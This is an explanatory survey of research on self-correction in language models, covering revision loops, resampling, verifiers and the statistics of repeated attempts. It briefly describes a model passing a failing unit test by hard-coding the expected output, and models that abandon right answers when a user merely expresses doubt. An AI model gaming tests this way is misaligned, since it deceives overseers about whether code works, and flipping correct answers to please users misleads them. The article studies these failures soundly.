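# Can AI systems reliably solve problems by trial and error? Evidence on self-correction in language models

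## What trial-and-error solving means for a language model

Trial-and-error problem solving means trying a solution, checking it, and using the outcome to try again. A language model, a program that writes text in response to a prompt, can work this way when other software runs it in a loop, asking for a solution, checking the result and asking again. A familiar example is a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests and edits the file again. Such an assistant is an *agent*, a language model that acts in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a test runner. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much the loop adds. It takes more computation than asking once, and asking several separate times is an alternative that needs little computation and works surprisingly well.

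### The loop, followed through one failing program

The loop has three steps: propose, test, revise. Each complete candidate solution is an *attempt*, and whatever accepts or rejects an attempt is a *verifier*, which could be a unit test, a proof checker or another model. Suppose the request is for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

```python
def median(numbers):
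    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function returns the correct median for a list with an odd number of entries. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. A unit test (a few lines of code that run the function on a fixed input and compare the output with the expected value) fails on this list. What happens next depends on what the software puts into the next prompt.

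A follow-up prompt could ask the model to look for mistakes in the function without giving it the test result. In this approach, called *intrinsic self-correction*, the model revises its answer using only its own review, with no new outside information. The model may well spot the problem, since even-length lists are a common source of errors. But the prompt would be the same if the function were correct, and it can lead the model to change a correct answer for the worse.

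Or the software could paste in the input, the code's output of 3, and the correct output of 2.5. This gives the model *external feedback*, which is information about the attempt from outside the model. The feedback narrows down the bug a great deal, but it also lets the model pass the test without fixing the bug, by adding a line that returns 2.5 whenever the input is exactly 1, 2, 3, 4. A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier passes a wrong attempt like this one.

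The remaining option is *resampling*, which means discarding the function and sending the original request again. Models generate text partly at random, so the second function may not repeat the first one's mistake. The test still determines which function to keep. Because the failed code never enters the prompt, resampling avoids *anchoring*, the tendency of a model to reproduce or lightly edit a failed attempt in its prompt.

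Revision can do harm as well as good, so describing a round of it takes two numbers. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong answers that the round turns right, and the *break rate* is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Many papers instead report these changes as shares of all answers, which can mislead. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, review its own answers to multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark. Of all the answers, 12.75% went from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. These shares are nearly equal, but only 35% of the answers were right to begin with, so the fix rate was about 20% (12.75 out of 65) and the break rate about 38% (13.25 out of 35). Overall accuracy fell by only half a point, although more than a quarter of the answers switched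 between right and wrong.

### Where the feedback comes from

Studies that use the word "self-correction" often test quite different things. They differ mainly in where the feedback comes from, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a "pivotal distinction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. If the median function improves after the model receives a test result, much of the improvement is due to the test. As Stav and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model could have found the mistake alone.

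An early survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, lists the sources of outside feedback that researchers had tried, including other trained models, tools such as code interpreters, reference works such as Wikipedia, and automatic scoring formulas. People can also give feedback, but this is slow and costs money. A score is easy to use in a program but gives little information about what went wrong, whereas a sentence or an error message can point to the faulty line.

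The most reliable source of feedback is an *oracle*, a verifier that is always right, often because it has the answer key. Other feedback comes partly from outside the model and partly from the model itself. When a model writes unit tests and an interpreter runs them, the output shows how the program behaves, but the expected values are still the model's guesses.

The source of feedback matters so much because a model has to detect an error before it can repair one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found that models could usually refine an answer given reliable feedback, but struggled to produce that feedback themselves. It noted exceptions for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check its list one name at a time.

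### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 made the loop popular, and most later work either builds on them or argues with them.

Self-Refine uses one model for every step and needs no extra training. The model writes a first output, gives feedback on it in response to a second prompt, and rewrites it using that feedback in response to a third. The last two steps repeat until the feedback contains no more changes to make or the software reaches a set number of rounds. This is intrinsic self-correction because the model receives no outside information.

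Its gains with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, were uneven. Scores rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on dialogue responses and from 27.3 to 36.0 on code optimisation, but hardly moved on mathematics. The dialogue scores are shares of a head-to-head vote between the first reply and the refined one, so they mean that judges preferred the refined reply about three times as often, not that three times as many replies were correct. The unevenness is not very surprising, because a model can nearly always make a chat reply fuller or friendlier on request, but to repair a wrong sum it must first find the wrong step.

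*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the other method, which splits the work among three parts. An actor makes the attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a third component, also a language model, writes a short note on what went wrong. The note goes into a memory that usually holds one to three notes, and the actor tries again with them in its prompt.

The Reflexion paper gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first trial, the agent picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its written reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The software reset the room, and the agent succeeded on the second trial in a few moves. In this form, Reflexion combines revision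 and resampling, since the agent starts afresh but keeps a note from the failure.

What counted as feedback varied from task to task:

- In ALFWorld a hand-written rule flagged a run when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. A comparison agent that got the same resets but no notes stopped improving after about the sixth.
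- For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests of its own. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, went from 80% to 91%.
- For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key.

On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same method lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to wrong programs passing the model's own tests, which ends the loop. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When they removed the tests on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, accuracy fell to 52%, below the 60% the model scored without the loop, because the model had no way to determine when to stop and broke working code.

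These methods are still not dependable with later models. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round each of Self-Refine and Reflexion on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and competition mathematics. Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's average from 34% to 36%, but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, from 69% to 61%. Reflexion did not change GPT-4o's average and lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 55%. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had no particular reason to tune these two, so the exact sizes of the drops are somewhat uncertain.

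### What a fair test of the loop needs

The Reflexion result on HotpotQA relies on the answer key, and anyone who has the key does not need the model. If the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the key, it also can never change a right answer to a wrong one, so the break rate is zero by construction. The first requirement of a fair test is therefore to keep the answer key out of the loop. When Huang and colleagues did this, they found that early gains on reasoning questions vanished. Some outside checks are still legitimate, such as a unit test that a programmer would have anyway.

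A fair test also needs a *matched budget*, meaning that each method gets the same number of attempts, tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) or dollars. Answering, critiquing and rewriting takes three calls to the model, so it should be compared with a majority vote over three separate answers, which researchers call self-consistency. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for "multi-agent debate", in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, above the 76.7% of a single answer but below the 88.2% of a majority vote over nine responses. Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval was not compared on a matched budget either, because the 80% reported beside it came from a single try per problem.

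The first prompt must also explain the task as well as the revision prompt does, or the improvement may come from the explanation. On a Self-Refine task that required writing text containing every word on a list, the published score rose from 44% to 67% after revision. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revision then lowered the score to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues found cruder faults in Self-Refine's first prompts that the later prompts did not share, including worked examples with wrong labels.

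Kamoi and colleagues apply the same principle to tools. If the revision step can search the web, the first attempt should have web search too. They reasonably exempt code interpreters, since there is no code to run until a first attempt exists.

### Two meanings of "reliably"

Even a perfectly fair test leaves open what it would mean for a model to solve a problem reliably. Take a model that succeeds on a task 80% of the time, with each run independent of the others. The chance that five runs all fail is 0.2 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.03%, so at least one run succeeds 99.97% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, which is only 33%. In general, for a success rate *p* and *k* runs:

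- at least one success: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which researchers write as pass@k
- success every time: *p*^*k*, which they write as pass^k

The second measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. *τ-bench* links the first measure to work such as programming, where good tests exist, and the second to work such as customer service, where each customer gets one run. The 99.97% is useful only if a verifier can identify a run that succeeded, because otherwise the user has five answers and doesn't know which to trust.

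Researchers don't know *p* exactly, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average. The standard correction is to calculate the fraction of all groups of *k* different runs in which every run succeeded. With 16 successes in 20 runs, this puts the chance of five straight successes at 28% instead of 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) compares the two methods.

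Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so a model's average success rate doesn't show how many tasks it solves every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If every task were equally hard, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, because it was nearly certain to succeed on many tasks and its failures were concentrated in the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

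A model's average pass rate is a poor guide to how it will perform over repeated attempts. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 29% and 28% of single runs. But Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed none that consistently. Kimi K3's successes were spread over more tasks, so it is the worse choice for unattended work but probably has more to gain from retries with a good check. Retries also have limits. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model on that benchmark, passed 69% of single runs and solved 87% of tasks at least once in eight runs, but failed the remaining 13% every time.

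All of these figures assume that a failed attempt does not change the outside world for later attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states this condition for the formulas and adds that the cost of a success has to include the failures before it. A wrong median function meets the condition because deleting it restores the starting point, but a refund to the wrong customer does not.

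## Mathematical models of when repeated attempts help

Whether another attempt is worth making depends on how often a fresh attempt succeeds, how often a revision fixes or breaks an answer, and how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer. With simple algebra, researchers can use rates measured over one round to forecast results for the tenth round or the thousandth attempt. These forecasts rest on simplifying assumptions, some of which have failed in experiments.

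### Accuracy over rounds of revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a model's accuracy after each round of intrinsic self-correction from two rates. The critique score (CS) is the fix rate. The confidence level (CL) is the share of right answers that stay right, so 1 − CL is the break rate.

After round *t*, the right answers are those that were right before and survived, plus the wrong ones that the round fixed:

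Acc_t = CL × Acc_(t−1) + CS × (1 − Acc_(t−1))

At one particular accuracy, a round breaks exactly as many answers as it fixes, so the score stops moving. Yang and colleagues call this level Upp. Putting Upp in place of both accuracies in the equation and solving gives

Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

which is the fix rate divided by the sum of the fix rate and the break rate. Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first equation leaves Acc_t − Upp = (CL − CS) × (Acc_(t−1) − Upp). Each round therefore multiplies the distance from Upp by the same factor, α = CL − CS. After *t* rounds, starting from an accuracy of Acc_0,

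Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right at first, with a fix rate of 10% and a break rate of 5%. The first round fixes 2 of the 20 wrong answers and breaks 4 of the 80 right ones, so the score drops to 78. It falls to about 73 after five rounds and approaches Upp, which is 10/15, or 67%. With a break rate of 1%, the first round still fixes 2 answers but breaks only 0.8 on average. The score then rises to about 85 after five rounds and approaches 91. The fix rate is the same in both cases, so the higher score comes entirely from breaking fewer right answers.

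The starting accuracy does not appear in Upp, so the rates that drag a model down from 80% would lift one that started at 50%. Revision helps when the answers it fixes, (1 − Acc_0) × CS, outnumber those it breaks, Acc_0 × (1 − CL). Rearranged, the condition is

CS / (1 − CL) > Acc_0 / (1 − Acc_0)

When a model starts at 80% accuracy, revision helps only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than four times the share of right answers it breaks. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, according to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026). At 95%, revision that breaks more than 1 in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

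This largely explains the early disappointing results with self-review. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems, its score fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so, as Reitich shows, the review fixed at most nine answers and broke between 8 and 17. The published totals are consistent with any fix rate from 0 to 100%. The balance point also makes the Claude Haiku 4.5 result from Stav and colleagues less surprising. A fix rate of about 20% and a break rate of about 38% put the balance point, Upp, at 34%, and the model started at 35%. More rounds would therefore keep swapping right and wrong answers without changing the score much.

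Liu and Meng also reach this condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, and propose it as a rule for when to iterate at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to each question separately in *MarkovScale*. They train small predictors to estimate the three probabilities for a question, and skip revision when the model's chance of being right the first time is above that question's Upp.

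Better models may gain less from self-correction because their higher accuracy raises the threshold for it to help, and their remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classifies 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, against 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in how it set up the problem. The paper's hypothesis is that these setup errors are harder to fix because a second look catches an arithmetic slip more easily than a wrong approach, but a comparison of a few models can't settle this.

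### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang and colleagues tested their formula by measuring the rates in a single round, predicting the results of later rounds, and then running five rounds. They used eight models, most of them small, and eight datasets ranging from school mathematics to short programs and yes-or-no reading questions. To prompt each new attempt, they just repeated the question. They tested only some of the 64 possible pairings of model and dataset, mainly one model on all the datasets and all the models on one dataset. They reported that the predicted and measured curves matched closely.

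They tested the formula on Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, by planting first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Accuracy converged to the same level, Upp, each time, as the formula predicts. Upp also depends on the prompt. When they added "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy on school mathematics fell round by round towards a lower Upp.

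The weak point is the assumption that both rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues plotted the rates over several rounds only for Llama3-8B, where they barely changed. There is good reason to expect them to change elsewhere, because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, of which 50 are slips that it fixes 40% of the time and 50 are errors it can never fix, and suppose it never changes a right answer to a wrong one. The first round fixes 20 of the 100, a fix rate of 20%. The second fixes 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the third about 7 of 68, or 11%. Each question's rate is constant, but the average falls as the slips are fixed and leave the pool. Extrapolating from the first round would give an eventual accuracy of 100%, but 50 of the errors would never be fixed.

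Several studies from 2026 found changes of this kind. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their answers up to five times but gained almost nothing after the first revision. The DeepSeek model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also stopped improving after one round, though GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third. The break rate may also rise. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less and less able to recognise the right answers still in the correction loop.

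The formula also assumes that only the current answer matters, not how the model got there. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested something close to this by giving models exact feedback on a text over eight revisions. Among runs still failing after the fourth revision, those that had repeated earlier outputs were less likely to succeed later, even after statistical adjustment for how far off the current draft was. Two drafts that are equally far off can therefore have different chances of success.

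The break-even condition is more trustworthy than the long-range forecast. For one round, the condition is simple arithmetic and must hold if the rates come from the same prompt and a similar mix of questions. But changing the prompt can change the rates a lot. When Reitich had the small model Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28. With extra material from another model in the prompt, it broke 100. The forecast for later rounds relies on a guess that the rates will stay the same, and it will tend to be too optimistic when some errors are much harder to fix than others.

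### Fresh attempts with a perfect check

With an oracle, the break rate is zero and the formula reduces to Acc_t = 1 − (1 − CS)^t × (1 − Acc_0). Accuracy then approaches 100% as t increases, as long as the fix rate, CS, is above zero.

Resampling is a special case in which each new attempt at a given problem succeeds with the same probability *p* as the first. Substituting *p* for both CS and Acc_0 gives the pass@k formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *k* is the total number of attempts.

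With an oracle, showing the model its failed attempt helps on a problem if it raises the chance of success above *p*, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds. It hurts if anchoring on the failed attempt pushes the chance below *p*. When a revision and a fresh attempt cost different amounts, the comparison should use the chance of success per dollar.

The formula holds for one problem at a time, and applying it to a benchmark's average success rate gives estimates that are far too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and doesn't need most of the ten tries on the easy ones.

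Differences in difficulty also change the shape of the curve. If *p* is 50% on every problem, ten attempts leave 0.1% unsolved, and each further attempt halves what remains. If *p* is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but the unsolved share after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and still 1% after a hundred. The problems that remain after *k* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, so further progress requires solving ever harder ones. On a benchmark with more very hard problems, the unsolved share may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*k*, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts. In code repair, recoveries cluster on problems the model could already solve, which fits this picture.

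The study that made these curves well known is from 2024. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. They estimated it with the same kind of correction as for pass^k. If *C* of *N* samples are correct, the chance that a random group of *k* contains at least one of them is

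1 − (number of ways to choose *k* from the *N* − *C* wrong samples) / (number of ways to choose *k* from all *N*)

With 2 correct samples out of 20, this gives a 45% chance of success in five attempts. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems over 10,000 attempts. For many models, the logarithm of coverage followed a power law in the number of attempts. A wide spread of problem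 difficulties produces this kind of slow, steady growth.

Brown and colleagues also found that the Pythia models, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. An oracle can only pick out a right answer if the model can produce one. Switching to a different model has limited benefit because models tend to struggle with the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems.

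### Fresh attempts with a fallible check

Without an oracle, accuracy can be far lower than coverage. On MATH, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the largest accuracy gain over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't do much better because its accuracy is limited by the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the "modal ceiling".

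A verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt has a limit of its own. Suppose that attempts on a problem are independent, that each is right with probability *p*, and that the verifier passes every right attempt but also passes a wrong one with probability *f*, the false-acceptance rate. The loop returns the first attempt that passes. On any given try, the chance of a right attempt that passes is *p*, and the chance of a wrong attempt that passes is (1 − *p*) × *f*. Otherwise the loop tries again, with the same odds as before. So the chance that the returned answer is right is

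*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The ceiling doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because more attempts make it more likely that one passes but don't make a passing attempt more likely to be right. With *f* at 10%, the ceiling is 81% when *p* is 30% and only 9% when *p* is 1%.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Ceiling if *f* = 10% | Ceiling if *f* = 1% | Ceiling if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
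| 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Long searches are most tempting on hard problems, which also need the most accurate verifiers. If only one attempt in a hundred is right, the verifier must pass no more than about one wrong attempt in 900 for an accepted answer to have a 90% chance of being right. Rejecting right attempts does less damage. If the verifier in the first example wrongly rejected half of the right attempts, the ceiling would fall from 81% to 68%. If *f* were zero, there would be no ceiling, and these wrong rejections would only make the search longer.

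Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then ran every program that passed against much larger hidden test suites to see which were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

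Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could match it. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The models and exact figures are now old, but the argument applies to any pair of models and any fallible verifier.

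Stroebl and colleagues' result and Iyengar's later one can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because they measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues counted the wrong programs among those that passed. Iyengar measured *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises as models get stronger, presumably because a strong model's failures are near misses. For example, a weak model with *p* at 30% and *f* at 10% has a ceiling of 81%, while a strong one with *p* at 80% and *f* at 20% has a ceiling of 95%. The strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

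Stroebl and colleagues also modeled how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. Their model has easy and hard problems, with values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. An attempt is right 87% of the time on easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The verifier passes a quarter of wrong attempts. The first attempt is about five times as likely to produce a correct program that passes as a wrong one that passes (56% against 11%). But each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard, raising the probability from 42% to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. By the third attempt, a wrong program that passes (21%) is more likely than a correct one (15%). If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even when computation is free.

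The experiments gave similar results. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models Stroebl and colleagues examined. The best number was considerably higher for some models when the penalty was small, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed.

Later theory has made the ceiling more exact without removing it. Iyengar proves that after *N* attempts, the success rate is at most *N* × *f* below what a verifier with no false acceptances would achieve. With *f* at 1%, five attempts lose at most five percentage points, so a mediocre verifier can be good enough for short searches. For long searches, checking each attempt several times and taking a majority vote helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Among wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems, a third were accepted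 by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

Extra checks can lower the ceiling. Suppose a judge accepts each right answer 80% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 30% are plausible enough that it accepts them 70% of the time, and it never accepts the rest. With one call per answer, it accepts 80% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. With a majority vote over very many calls, it accepts 100% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, because all the plausible wrong answers pass. False acceptances grow by a larger factor than correct ones, and if half of the attempts are right, the ceiling falls from 79% to 77%. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

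*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models repeated runs of the whole loop by dividing a system's errors into those its verifier can detect and those it can't. Each round removes a fraction of the detectable errors, so their number shrinks towards zero. The undetectable errors remain, except for any the system happens to fix by generalising from its corrections. The model assumes that the verifier's blind spots stay the same from round to round, which the paper describes as its least realistic assumption.

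### When partial feedback shortens the search

The models so far assume that feedback shows only whether an attempt is correct. Feedback that also shows which part is wrong can matter far more than the number of attempts. The classic example comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, which describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, or 100^10 = 10^20 combinations. A burglar who can tell only whether the door opens would try half of them on average, about 5 × 10^19. But if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with an average of about 50 tries per dial and 500 in total.

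Suppose a program has five independent parts and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt is right 1 time in 32, so resampling the whole program until an oracle accepts it takes 32 attempts on average. If the feedback identifies the wrong parts and the model rewrites only those, the average falls to just under four rounds, because the model keeps the parts that already work instead of regenerating them.

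This works only if the parts are separable. If Simon's dials clicked only in pairs, when both were right, the burglar would need about 25,000 tries. If they clicked only in groups of five, he would need about 10^10. Lists are easy to separate into parts, which is why Kamoi and colleagues count tasks with decomposable answers among the few where a model can correct itself unaided. Programs are harder to separate because a change that repairs one function can break another. Suppose each round fixes a wrong part half the time but also breaks a right part 10% of the time. By the formula for Upp, each of five parts will settle at being right 83% of the time, and all five will be right only 40% of the time. The loop then needs a reliable check of the whole program so that it can stop when all five parts are right.

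The burglar also has to remember which settings have failed. A burglar who picked settings at random and forgot the earlier tries would need about 1,000 tries instead of 500. One who kept returning to the same few wrong settings might never finish. This resembles the repeating runs in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, where the models got stuck even though the feedback was accurate.

Finally, the clicks have to be reliable. Suppose each wrong setting also has a 1% chance of clicking, which adds about one false click per dial. A burglar who stops at the first click gets each dial right 63% of the time and all ten right only 1% of the time. The burglar can still recover if the door reliably shows whether a full combination is correct. Testing every setting of every dial takes 1,000 tries and leaves about two candidates per dial, or roughly 1,000 combinations to try on the door.

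A dial that is silent at its right setting and clicks at a wrong one is worse. A burglar who trusts the clicks will never open the safe. A burglar who suspects that exactly one dial is faulty, but doesn't know which, can still open it by changing one dial at a time, in at most 990 further tries. If any number of the ten dials might be faulty, the clicks are worthless and the search is back to nearly 10^20 combinations. The median function that passes its test through a special case is like a false click, because a loop that relies on the test will move on to other parts of the program with the bug still in place.

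## Experiments where a model reviews its own answer without outside help

Self-review is the easiest form of trial and error to set up because it needs no tests, tools or answer key. Researchers disagree about whether it works. The debate intensified in 2023, when Huang and colleagues published negative results, and much of the later research was designed to extend or overturn those results.

### The 2023 results with and without an answer key

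Huang and colleagues used three prompts to have the model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. They ran up to two rounds of this on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and on CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In one version, they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, as in the earlier papers that had reported large gains. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

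| Model and questions | First answer | With answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The scores with the answer key are less impressive than they look, particularly on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had tried two of the four remaining options at random on each question it missed, it would have found half of the missed answers on average. Its score would have risen to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing this way but scored only 85.5% by reviewing, probably because it often repeated its first choice.

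Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 did correct some mistakes. One problem asked for the cost of gift bags at $2 each, with 16 guests invited and 0.75 bags per invited guest to allow for people who don't turn up. GPT-3.5 allowed for absences twice, by subtracting the absent guests and then multiplying by 0.75, and got $18. When it reviewed its answer, it found the mistake and corrected the total to $24. But it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options tend to look relevant to the question, so a model looking for a better answer can easily settle on a wrong one.

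The review prompt for GPT-3.5 also included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on two other models. The mildest asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and to explain. After two rounds with that wording, GPT-4-Turbo scored half a percentage point lower on each set of questions. That is a difference of one question out of 200, which is not evidence of harm or benefit. With the same prompt, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62% to 41.5% on GSM8K.

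Huang and colleagues' other two experiments, described in the first section, weakened the case for debate and Self-Refine. With six responses, a majority vote also beat debate, but by only two points (85.3% against 83.2%) instead of the five described earlier. On constrained writing, rerunning Self-Refine's original prompts raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. But this took seven calls to the model, and the result was still well below that of a single call with a clearer first prompt.

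Huang and colleagues suggest a general reason for the failures. If the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can give. A request for review adds no information, so it can only shift the model towards an answer that suits the original prompt and the request combined. This argument assumes that checking an answer is no easier for the model than producing one, which is wrong on some tasks.

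### Doubt as the only feedback

A user can also prompt a review by expressing doubt. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks, on topics such as law, science and logical fallacies, then challenged each answer with one of five short replies. They call this the FlipFlop experiment. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

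The wording of the challenge strongly affected the results. "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57% and lowered accuracy by 23 points. The second wording tests more than self-review because it contains the user's opinion, and models trained to please people tend to adopt their users' opinions. Even so, the user had given no reason to think the answer was wrong.

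Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But 88% of its answers were right to begin with, so out of 100 answers it would abandon about nine right ones and three or four wrong ones, and not every change to a wrong answer produces a right one. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. This illustrates the threshold from the previous section, because GPT-4 had some ability to detect its own errors but still lost accuracy by acting on it.

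All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, and their results varied widely. Claude 1.3 lost 35 points, while Google's PaLM-Bison lost 5.5. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how any current assistant responds to doubt.

### Checking puzzles and plans

Many people expected self-review to work because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubted that checking is also easier for language models. If a model mostly retrieves text similar to its training data, there is no particular reason for it to be better at checking than at solving, however few steps a check takes.

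Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- Blocksworld: plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a required order.
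- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same planning problems with unrelated words in place of the usual names, so that an action might be "succumb".

GPT-4 proposed a solution and then, in a separate prompt, judged and criticised it. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all previous attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's judgement with a sound verifier, a short program that checks solutions exactly. They varied how much feedback the program gave the model, and finally removed the history so that each attempt started afresh.

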